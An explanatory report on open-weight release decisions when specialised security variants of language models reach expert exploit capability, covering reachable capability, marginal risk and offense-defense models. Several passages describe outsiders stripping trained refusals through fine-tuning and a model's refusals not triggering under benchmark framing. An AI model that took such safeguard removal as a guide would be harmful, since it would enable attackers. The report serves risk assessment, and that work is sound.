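# Releasing a general-purpose language model when a specialised variant reaches expert level at offensive tasks

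## What is being released, and what counts as a specialised variant

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text, including computer code, from very large amounts of existing text. Some companies that build these models keep them on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the trained model, which anyone can then download, run and change. Deciding whether to publish has become harder as models have become better at programming, because much of the skill needed to repair software can also be used to break into it.

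Suppose a laboratory wants to publish a coding model. It has trained a second version further on security work, and this version matches human experts at finding flaws in software and proving that an attacker could use them. The laboratory intends to publish only the first version. How much should the second version's results weigh in that decision? A similar case arose in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai held back its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company did so because it considered the model highly capable at finding and exploiting security flaws.

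### How a model is made and published

A model's behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers inside a neural network. Developers set these numbers in two phases of training. In the first, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing and code, and the developer adjusts the weights each time to make the right continuation a little more likely. The resulting pretrained base has learned a great deal about language and programming, but it makes a poor assistant because it only continues whatever text it receives.

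Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In fine-tuning on examples, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it imitates examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training reinforces the habits that led to high scores. People often use "fine-tuning" for any further training, including reinforcement learning. A general model, meaning the general-purpose language model whose release is in question, has normally gone through both pretraining and post-training, and its tendency to refuse harmful requests comes largely from post-training.

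The developer can offer the finished model as a hosted service. The weights then stay on its own machines, and users only send requests and receive answers, so the developer has many ways to intervene. For its security programme, Daybreak, OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their activity, restricts them to approved uses and, from September 2026, requires hardware security keys on individual accounts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). A host can also close an account or withdraw the model. Such measures are safeguards, which include anything that limits misuse, whether around the model, like filters and vetting, or inside it, like trained refusals.

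An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and alter. The developer's filters and vetting offer no protection when others run the model themselves, because requests do not pass through the developer's machines. Trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove the model's safety controls and fine-tune it themselves, as Axios noted in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

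Publication is also irreversible. The developer can delete the file from its own site or release a safer successor, but existing copies will keep working. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, used this as a selling point for an earlier model, telling customers who feared losing access to hosted services that nobody could remotely switch off a copy on their own machines. Nobody can switch off an attacker's copy either, and the attacker can modify it with fine-tuning techniques developed after its release. A laboratory deciding whether to publish therefore has to consider future techniques as well as current ones.

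### Where specialised variants come from

A specialised variant is a general model, or its pretrained base, that someone has trained further for one narrow field. Who does that training matters a good deal to the laboratory in the example.

In the simplest case, the developer makes the specialised variant itself. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and announced it in August 2026 for approved users only. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, followed in November. Such a developer has both models and can run them on the same tests. It also knows how much data, computing and expert labour the extra training took, which would help in judging whether an outsider could repeat it. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber does not include these figures.

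Outsiders can make variants too, once they have the weights. They start from the finished network, so they don't have to repeat the computation used to train it. The developer does not choose their data or their purpose, and may never see the result. Before release, the developer needs to estimate reachable capability, which is the best performance an outsider could get from the weights with a given budget, data and skill. Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) attempted such an estimate for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, by training the most dangerous versions they could.

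General post-training can also produce the skill without any separate product. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general model, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places it at Critical, the top level of the company's scale for cyber capability. No dedicated OpenAI cyber model reached that level until two months later. The skill also appears in models other than flagships. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three general models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the one it built for speed and low cost, as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical.

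Performance on offensive tasks can improve quickly. One common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a security puzzle in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on such challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, that November.

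Some of this may not be a by-product of learning to code. The training section of Astra's system card mentions diverse data and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, but it doesn't list the tasks, which may well have included security exercises. It can also be unclear whether a model is general or a variant. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same base as its predecessor and owes all its gains to post-training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so one could reasonably call it either. The distinction matters to the laboratory because, when general post-training has already produced the skill, the coding model is itself the expert and there is no weaker model to publish.

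### Skill and willingness

A specialised variant may outperform the model it came from because it is more capable or because it refuses less often. Test scores may not distinguish between these causes, since a model that refuses a task scores zero on it even if it could have completed it.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for both. To measure refusals, the company counted how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, its predecessor GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. OpenAI also tested Sol in the configuration it gives to approved defenders, which removes the filters around the model. Sol still completed only 2.0%, so nearly all of its refusals of these requests came from the model itself.

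The gap between the general model's 2% and the variant's 95% is a difference in compliance. ExploitBench tests closely related work, building exploits against a web browser component. Under its standard settings, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the same configuration that had turned down 98% of requests in the other test, presumably because the benchmark's framing did not set off its refusals. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and nobody outside the company has repeated them in this form, but they are enough to show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of low skill.

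Skill and willingness can also change separately. An outsider who only removes the refusals from downloaded weights gets a variant that differs mainly in willingness. Training a model on security puzzles without changing its refusals would mainly change its skill. Developers who make variants for security professionals tend to want both changes. OpenAI described its June 2026 update of GPT-5.5-Cyber as "more permissive and more capable" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). A variant may far outscore its general model because the general model was refusing tasks, so that is worth checking first.

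### The stages of offensive work

Defenders do much of the same work as attackers, at least until someone breaks into a real target. An offensive-relevant task is one whose skill serves both. These tasks fall roughly into four stages:

- Finding a flaw. Someone reads the code, or runs the program on unusual inputs, and picks out a place where it might misbehave.
- Confirming it. The suspicion may be wrong, so the next job is to reproduce the fault and show that it is real.
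- Exploiting it. An exploit is a working demonstration that turns the flaw into control or access the attacker should not have. Modern software has layers of protection against this, and getting through them may take several flaws in combination.
- Running a whole intrusion. The attacker gets into an organisation's systems, moves from machine to machine, avoids notice and reaches some goal, such as stealing data.

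A model that is expert at finding flaws is not necessarily expert at confirming or exploiting them. Conventional scanners flag suspicious patterns in code, but somebody often has to investigate further to learn whether an attacker could use them, as PCQuest explained in its 2026 coverage of GPT-6 Cyber. According to the same article, OpenAI's automated pipeline reproduced 1,724 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and produced working exploits for 948 of them. Those exploits give more power to someone who already has limited access to a machine, but do not necessarily let anyone attack it over the internet.

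Even within the exploit stage, difficulty depends on how many protections an attacker must get past. Using GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's researchers found a serious flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. An attacker using only that flaw would still have been confined to a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Escaping it generally requires another flaw, which the model also found.

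The benchmark results show this too. In ExploitGym, a model gets a known flaw and has to write a working exploit in a controlled environment. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. ExploitBench leaves more of the protections on and gives the model less information about the flaw. Sol did better there when each model had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed with 600. On a third test, which rewarded both finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber again scored below Sol. OpenAI attributed this to shorter, less detailed reports, which would matter to a defender who has to act on them but hardly at all to an attacker.

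Carrying out a whole intrusion also requires choosing a way in, keeping track of an unfamiliar network, and recovering when a step fails. An intruder with a stolen password may need no exploit at all, so a model that is mediocre at finding flaws could still be a real help. A model could also be expert at exploits but poor at intrusions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which GPT-6 Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to fully compromise the machine underneath. It then went from an ordinary user's account to complete control of a hardened operating system. This is very advanced exploit work, but none of the tests described is an intrusion into a defended organisation. The laboratory in the example would have to say what its variant is expert at, against which protections, and with how much human direction.

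### The High and Critical levels

Companies and journalists often report cyber capability on the scale in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The table summarises the scale's two thresholds. In the table, a zero-day exploit is one that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists yet.

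| Level | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | The model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats |
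| Critical | With tools but no human intervention, the model can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems; or, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, it can complete the making of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |

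OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the commitment also covers development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

A model can meet either cyber definition through exploit work alone or through whole operations, so an outsider cannot tell from the label which of the two it can do. The evidence OpenAI published for Astra fits the exploit condition.

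Both cyber definitions depend on automation, scale and how hardened the target is. Neither mentions human experts, so "matches human experts" does not correspond to either level. A variant that audits code as well as a good professional, but needs a person to direct each step, could fall short of Critical and perhaps of High. A variant below High could still be harmful, because OpenAI set the scale for catastrophes and a great deal of ordinary crime falls below it.

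The wording dates from version 2 of the framework, released in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI repeated the Critical definition almost unchanged in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and in September it applied the definition to Astra. The wording may soon change, because OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to better reflect what future models can do.

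Most of the evidence on specialised variants comes from cybersecurity, and some comes from biology. A computer can check whether an exploit works, but nobody can responsibly test help with a biological weapon from start to finish, so researchers in biology rely on questions and partial tasks. Wallace and colleagues trained worst-case versions of gpt-oss for both fields. Results from one field do not transfer directly to the other, because OpenAI's High capability threshold depends on how much the model helps a novice in biology and on how much of the work it can automate in cybersecurity.

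## What a variant's performance shows about the general model

A laboratory that publishes its coding model and keeps its stronger security model private has in effect also released every model that outsiders can afford to make by retraining the one they download. If the laboratory made its security model from the same weights at modest cost, other people could probably make one too.

### The argument, premise by premise

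The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, and the developer can neither prevent this nor undo the release.
2. Further training can make a model much better at offensive-relevant tasks than the version the developer published.
3. Some people who would misuse such a variant can afford to make it, or can get it from somebody who has made it.
4. A developer deciding whether to publish should count the harm it can foresee others doing with models made from its weights.

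If all four conditions hold, the developer should judge the release by what the model could be adapted to do and treat the shipped model's score as a starting point.

Few people dispute that outsiders can retrain open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The paper says that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough training on enough data, so protections inside the model can at best make harmful retraining expensive. This freedom to retrain is also a large part of why open weights are useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they let groups with fewer resources build on existing systems, and that developers can tune them for jobs such as legal drafting.

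The gain from extra training varies. In *CyberFactory* (2026), a security variant called OpenAegis solved 58.1% of the tasks on a benchmark of software flaws, against 29.6% for Qwen 3.5, the general model it came from. Small models can gain a lot on a narrow job. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained on one network-defence task at a one-time cost, scored 216.80 on a measure where lower is better, while the best untuned proprietary model scored 511.16. The proprietary models were a weak comparison, because they came from their makers' cheaper ranges and also lost to a baseline that involved no reasoning.

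Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because retraining and running such models takes substantial computing and expertise. They also point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result. Ordinary users can then run, and misuse, a variant they could not have made themselves.

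The most contestable premise is the moral one, that a developer should answer for foreseeable harm from retrained versions of its model. We don't usually blame the maker of a general tool for everything that buyers build with it, and responsibility arguably lies with whoever does the retraining. The reply is that publication is the developer's last chance to intervene. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for its own open-weight release. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Tse and colleagues go further by proposing to assess the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. Staff of Z.ai, which publishes its own weights, co-wrote their framework, so support for the premise is not limited to opponents of open release. Even if a developer counts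 the foreseeable harm, the decision also depends on the benefits of release.

### The argument in symbols

Let M be the published weights and B an attacker's budget. Write R(M, B) for the set of models that the attacker can obtain from M within B, including M itself. Write C(m) for the capability of a model m, for example the share of a fixed set of tasks that it completes. Reachable capability is the highest value in the set:

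C∗(M, B) = max { C(m) : m ∈ R(M, B) }

Now suppose that somebody has made a variant v from M at cost c. If c is no more than B, and the attacker can also obtain the necessary data and skills, then v belongs to R(M, B), and so

C∗(M, B) ≥ C(v)

This inequality links the variant's performance to the general model, M. It requires only that somebody can turn M into an expert within the budget, so M need not be an expert already. A larger budget never lowers C∗, because the attacker can leave money unspent. For a fixed budget, C∗ tends to rise after release as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, even though the published weights stay the same.

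An attacker's budget includes skill and time as well as money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Only the top two of the five tiers of technical sophistication include the ability to change a model's weights, so an attacker with $5 million and no competent engineer may achieve less than one with $50,000 and a good engineer.

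Developers seldom specify the attacker's budget, B, and without it nobody can check their claims about reachable capability. In April 2026 Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve companies and found one fairly specific description of an attacker, in the AI company Magic's policy: someone with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, and major publishers of open weights such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly disclosed nothing of the kind.

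The relevant cost c is the attacker's, which may be lower or higher than the figure in the developer's accounts. An attacker could skip false starts that the developer paid for, especially if the developer publishes its method. But the developer may also treat its engineers, software and prepared data as free, when an attacker would have to find them.

Running the finished model costs money too. On *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark that uses historical software flaws, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11.0% of tasks with a limit of $5 per task and on 19.2% with a limit of $10. C(v) therefore means little unless we know how much was spent running the variant, and an attacker has to divide B between making the variant and using it.

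With an unlimited budget, C∗ would no longer depend on M, because the attacker could ignore the published weights and train a model from scratch. This is a reason to keep B realistic, though even a realistic budget can come close to removing that dependence. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally capable model. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. Expertise, data and failed runs may have been a greater obstacle to that attacker than the price of the final run. Assessing marginal risk means asking how much of C∗ a release adds to what attackers could reach anyway.

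### Why a weak variant proves much less than a strong one

One strong variant is enough to show that C∗ is high, provided that the test is sound and the attacker could have made the variant, but a weak variant does not show that C∗ is low. If C(v) is 10%, C∗ is at least 10% but could still be 90%. To establish an upper limit on C∗, the developer would have to show that no model in R(M, B) exceeds it, and nobody can train them all. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

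A small experiment in *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) shows how much a model's performance can depend on the training method. The researchers wanted a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle security in a scripting language. When they applied reinforcement learning to it directly, the intermediate results were so bad that they stopped the run. When they first fine-tuned it on examples, it reached 96.7% on one measure of code analysis, and reinforcement learning then raised that to between 97.5% and 97.7%. A developer who had tried only reinforcement learning might have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

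The researchers relate their failure to earlier findings that reinforcement learning tends to work only when the starting model already succeeds some of the time. If that is right, a variant that owes its skill mainly to reinforcement learning shows what others could make from M, and it also means M could probably solve some of the tasks already. An attacker with an automatic way of checking answers might then get part of the benefit without any training, by running M many times and keeping the answers that pass.

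Modest gains are common and easy to over-interpret. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning added 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points on two cybersecurity tests. Those figures measure the effect of one training recipe on one 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show what a different team could do with the same model.

A weak result is more informative when the tester has better methods, more data, more computing and more time than every attacker it is worried about. Tse and colleagues describe simulated attacks on the weights as giving tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour. Each attack actually gives another lower bound, which approximates an upper bound only if the tester tried harder than outsiders will. This condition is hard to meet. OpenAI used its most effective internal methods on gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues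 acknowledged that their training data were small and included no real-world zero-days, and that their tools were basic. METR (2025), an evaluation organisation that reviewed the work, could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using obtainable data, a deadline that people who download the weights don't face.

### Where the argument can fail

A strong variant sets a lower bound on C∗ only if the attacker could also have made it, which might not be true for several reasons.

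Expert data may be hard to get. Wallace and colleagues noted that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology data, so the price of computing alone would understate what that variant required. Security data are easier to produce because a computer can check many of the answers. For *CyberForge* (2026), researchers planted verified flaws in software projects, recorded other models working on the resulting tasks, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 models on the recordings. A similar method could replace a private collection of expert examples, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

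The developer may also have private reinforcement learning environments. Outsiders would have to build substitutes, and how well these work depends on whether skill learned in one environment carries over to another. The CyberForge variants kept some of their gains in a different environment, which suggests that an attacker would not need an exact copy of the developer's.

The computing needed to train a variant of a very large model can be a barrier, but some training methods need less of it. The CyberForge researchers, for example, left all the original weights fixed and trained only small sets of additional numbers, known as low-rank adapters. Tse and colleagues think skilled developers with a single server could use this technique. Once somebody publishes a finished variant, others can use it without training their own.

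Part of a variant's score may come from the software and instructions around it. The CyberFactory researchers gave a general model, GLM 5.2, guidance on analysing flaws without changing its weights. It solved 46.5% of tasks in 15-minute attempts with the guidance and 43.3% in one-hour attempts without it. The comparison is rough because the number of runs also differed, but the guidance seems to have made up for having much less time. When tools supply the skill, the cost of training the variant is a poor measure of how easily others could reach the same capability. Public tools make it cheaper to reach than c, while a company's private system may keep it out of reach until somebody rebuilds that system. A developer can separate the effect of the tools from that of the training by running the general model and the variant with identical tools and time limits, as the CyberFactory researchers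 did for Qwen 3.5 and OpenAegis.

A variant's expert performance is poor evidence about the general model if the developer built the variant from a different model. For example, an expert version of a large private model shows little about a small model that the laboratory wants to publish. The case is less clear when the developer trained the variant from the general model's pretrained base rather than from the general model itself. Further training would probably bring the general model to a similar level, and the developer could check by repeating the variant's training on the general model.

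A variant can also gain skill by training on examples produced by another model, as in CyberForge. If that model is publicly available, attackers can use it the same way. If it is the laboratory's own unreleased expert, they can't, so the variant's performance overstates what they could achieve.

In all of these cases the developer loses a lower bound on C∗ without gaining an upper bound. Even if outsiders could not repeat one expensive training run, they might reach the same skill by a cheaper route.

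### Hosted models

The argument is much weaker for a hosted general model. Customers can write prompts and attach tools, but they cannot retrain the weights unless the host lets them. OpenAI can offer GPT-5.6 Sol widely and restrict GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users, as long as Sol's customers cannot turn Sol into Cyber.

This changes where a developer should set its limits. Suppose it considers a capability of T unacceptable in attackers' hands. For a hosted model, it can compare T with the capability of the system customers get, including its filters and refusals. For open weights, it has to compare T with C∗(M, B). If retraining can raise the score by D, so that C∗(M, B) = C(M) + D, the release reaches the limit when C(M) reaches T − D. Tse and colleagues likewise conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower as-released capability than a hosted one.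 They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards widens with scale, so a developer should not reuse a value of D measured on a smaller model.

Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, and Tse and colleagues note that it can override a hosted model's guardrails. The host can still inspect the training data and keeps its usual controls over accounts.

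### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory wants to publish a general model, M, that completes 20 of 100 exploit tasks. It has decided that a model that completes 60 would be too capable to put in attackers' hands. Its staff have made three variants of M.

| Variant | Cost to an outsider | Tasks completed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $5,000 | 35 | Public data and one skilled developer |
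| Team | $400,000 | 62 | Manufactured practice tasks and engineers who can run reinforcement learning |
| Expert | $6 million | 85 | The same kind of engineers, plus the laboratory's private exercises |

A small criminal group with $40,000 and one skilled developer can make the Light variant, so its reachable capability is at least 35. A richer group with $8 million and a team of engineers can make the Team variant, so its reachable capability is at least 62, which is over the laboratory's limit. The richer group can also afford the Expert variant but lacks the private exercises. If it can build adequate substitutes with the remaining $2 million, its reachable capability is at least 85. Otherwise, the three variants show only that it is at least 62.

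If the laboratory had stopped after making the Light variant, it would have seen a score of 35 and might have released M, even though M would have been just as dangerous.

The small group can also gain capability after release. The richer group might publish the Team variant, or a security company might publish a similar one to help defenders. The small group could then download it for free, raising the capability it can reach from at least 35 to at least 62. At $10 per attempt, its $40,000 would pay for 4,000 attempts. Even if nobody publishes a variant, the cost of making the Team variant might halve every year, falling from $400,000 to $40,000 in a little over three years. The small group could then pay for the training itself, but it would also need people able to run it.

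## Weighing help to defenders against help to attackers

A release adds little to the abilities of an attacker who already has a model just as good. Suppose the richer group in the invented example can complete 62 exploit tasks by retraining the laboratory's model, or 60 by spending the same money on a model that is already public. The release then lets that group complete only two more tasks, even though 62 is over the laboratory's limit.

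### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between the world with the release and the world without it. Over some stated period:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

Here E[harm] is expected harm, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Marginal risk can be negative, if defenders use the model to remove more danger than attackers create with it. The second term is the baseline, which should include:

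- Existing open models, along with whatever attackers could make by retraining them. Comparing a worst-case variant of the new model with untouched versions of the old ones would exaggerate the risk.
- Hosted models, to the extent that attackers can really use them. Some attackers get past refusals or buy access through intermediaries.
- Ordinary tools. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it misbehaves, were finding flaws long before language models could, and the penetration-testing toolkit Metasploit is free.
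- Releases expected soon. If a rival is certain to publish an equal model in three months, withholding this one buys about three months.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step framework for this comparison. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, establishes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

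Kapoor and colleagues also applied their framework to automated flaw-finding and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with such models, and defenders could use the same technology. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. A laboratory with an expert variant can't take any of these assumptions for granted. They also warned that the framework could not settle a release decision alone, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of withholding a model.

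The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same idea in its 2024 report on open weights. The report's security chapter, *Public Safety*, called the marginal cyber risk unclear. Attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so open models might only continue that trend. NTIA thought help with phishing might add the most risk in the near term. Both assessments predate models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened browsers.

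Later work has kept the concept but criticised how developers use it. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. They add that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes the comparison separately for each type of actor. This is a useful revision because the same release might help an amateur a great deal while giving a state agency almost nothing.

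### The ratchet objection

Suppose each new open model raises expected annual harm by 8% over the level set by the previous one. Each developer can truthfully say that its release makes little difference compared with the previous model, but after ten releases, expected harm has more than doubled (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16).

OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it posed no greater danger than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call this standard a "moving target". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly describes a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small increases in risk from successive releases add up.

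One reply is to fix a limit on total risk in advance, as the 2025 safety report recommends. In the invented series, a limit of 25% above the starting level would stop the third release. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity are also fixed, because they describe what a model can do regardless of what its competitors can do. Another reply is to fix the date of the baseline. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so later models cannot raise the baseline. The safety report also notes that better defences, if they are built, can keep marginal risk low as models improve.

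Fixed limits are less useful once several equally capable models are public, because withholding another prevents little harm and may deprive defenders of a better tool. Even if the total risk exceeds the limit, one developer's restraint may not reduce it. A limit works much better if every developer observes it, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for open release.

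Expected releases are the part of the baseline that is easiest to abuse. If two laboratories each assume that the other will publish, both can calculate a marginal risk near zero and both will publish, even if neither would have gone first. A reasonable rule would let a developer exceed a fixed limit only when equivalent models are already public.

### Who gains from the same skill

An attacker and a defender can run the same model on the same code and get the same list of flaws, but they can do quite different things with the list.

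A criminal group needs only one competent user to benefit from the model, whereas thousands of separate organisations have to adopt it before software in general becomes safer. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag in security, points out that defenders gain nothing from a capability they don't invest in.

Defenders must also be able to act on a finding. A program's maintainers can change the code and protect everybody who installs the new version, but a hospital running the program can often do little but wait for them to do so. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing source code helps defenders more than hackers, partly because knowledge of flaws prompts programmers to fix them. This reasoning applies to a published model only where somebody maintains the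 vulnerable code.

Fixing a flaw takes time after it is found. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) compare the two sides' work in *The Oracle's Gambit*: the attacker finds a flaw and builds an exploit, while the defender finds it, writes a fix, tests it, ships it and waits for users to install it. They use a figure of about 63 days for the average time organisations in the software sector take to remediate a flaw. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can now work back from it to an exploit in hours instead of the days or weeks it once took.

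More attackers can start targeting a flaw while it remains unfixed. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this as a branching process, in which attackers already targeting a flaw attract others. In this model, finding flaws and fixing them are separate bottlenecks for defenders. A language model that triples the number of valid reports does little to help a maintainer who already has more reports than she can handle. Some systems, such as old routers that their makers no longer support, never receive fixes, so finding their flaws faster helps only attackers.

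Biology looks worse for defenders. In an example from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a stronger protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity.

### How the balance changes as both sides improve

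Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In their simplest model, a system has N flaws. The attacker makes A units of effort and the defender D, and each unit yields one expected discovery until there are none left to find. The two sides search independently. The attacker gains a zero-day when it finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days, S, is:

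E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days when each side finds two flaws, and 2.5, the highest value, when each finds five. The number falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use, but later the defender has found nearly all of them and extra effort leaves the attacker with fewer.

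This is a reason for optimism about very capable models, but only if defenders get past the peak of the curve. New code keeps adding flaws. A stronger model may also find flaws that weaker ones could not, which raises N and can put both sides back on the rising part of the curve.

Defenders benefit when they find the same flaws as attackers, because a flaw that both sides find does not become a zero-day. The overlap might be large if both sides use the same published model, but smaller if the attacker has trained a specialised variant and the maintainers use the general model. The attacker would then keep more zero-days.

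The formula assumes that a flaw is patched as soon as it is discovered. To be useful for a release decision, it needs to account for the delay before patching and use a more concrete measure of harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "balance" can refer to the extent of damage, the difficulty of attack and several other things. The example below measures harm by how long machines stay exposed.

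### A worked example with patch delays

All the numbers in this example are invented. Large vendors' software contains 100 flaws, and software from small projects contains another 100. Each flaw affects 100,000 machines. Attackers and defenders each find one flaw a week in each group with existing tools, and five a week with the new model. They search independently, and a fix reaches the machines four weeks after defenders find the flaw.

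A flaw is exposed from the time attackers find it until the fix arrives. An exposed machine-day is one machine with one exposed flaw for one day. If D is the number of flaws already fixed, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the expected number of exposed flaws at any moment. Ten weeks after an immediate release, attackers have found 50 of the 100 flaws in each group. Defenders have also found 50, but only 30 fixes have arrived, so the expected number of exposed flaws in each group is 50 × 70/100 = 35.

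The table gives totals for a full year. Under delayed release, large vendors get the model immediately and everyone else, including attackers, gets it eight weeks later. Under vetted access, only large vendors get it during the year.

| Policy | Attackers have no equal model | Attackers already have an equal model | No equal model, but 10% of machines never receive fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,310 | 4,310 | 1,370 |
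| Immediate release | 800 | 800 | 1,310 |
| Delayed release | 590 | 1,150 | 1,030 |
| Vetted access | 740 | 2,560 | 850 |

*Exposed machine-days in one year, in millions; all figures invented.*

If attackers have no equal model, delayed release is best, because large vendors get a head start and small projects eventually get the tool. If attackers already have an equal model, immediate release is by far the best, because small projects search for flaws at a fifth of the attackers' speed while access is restricted. When a tenth of the machines never receive fixes, vetted access is best, because attackers never get the faster tool and those machines are harmed less.

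Which option does more harm also depends on the period counted. In the first column, immediate release has produced 800 million exposed machine-days after 24 weeks, compared with about 355 million with no release, but the total with no release is higher from around week 38. A developer that counted harm over six months would therefore find immediate release more harmful, while one that counted over a year would find it less harmful.

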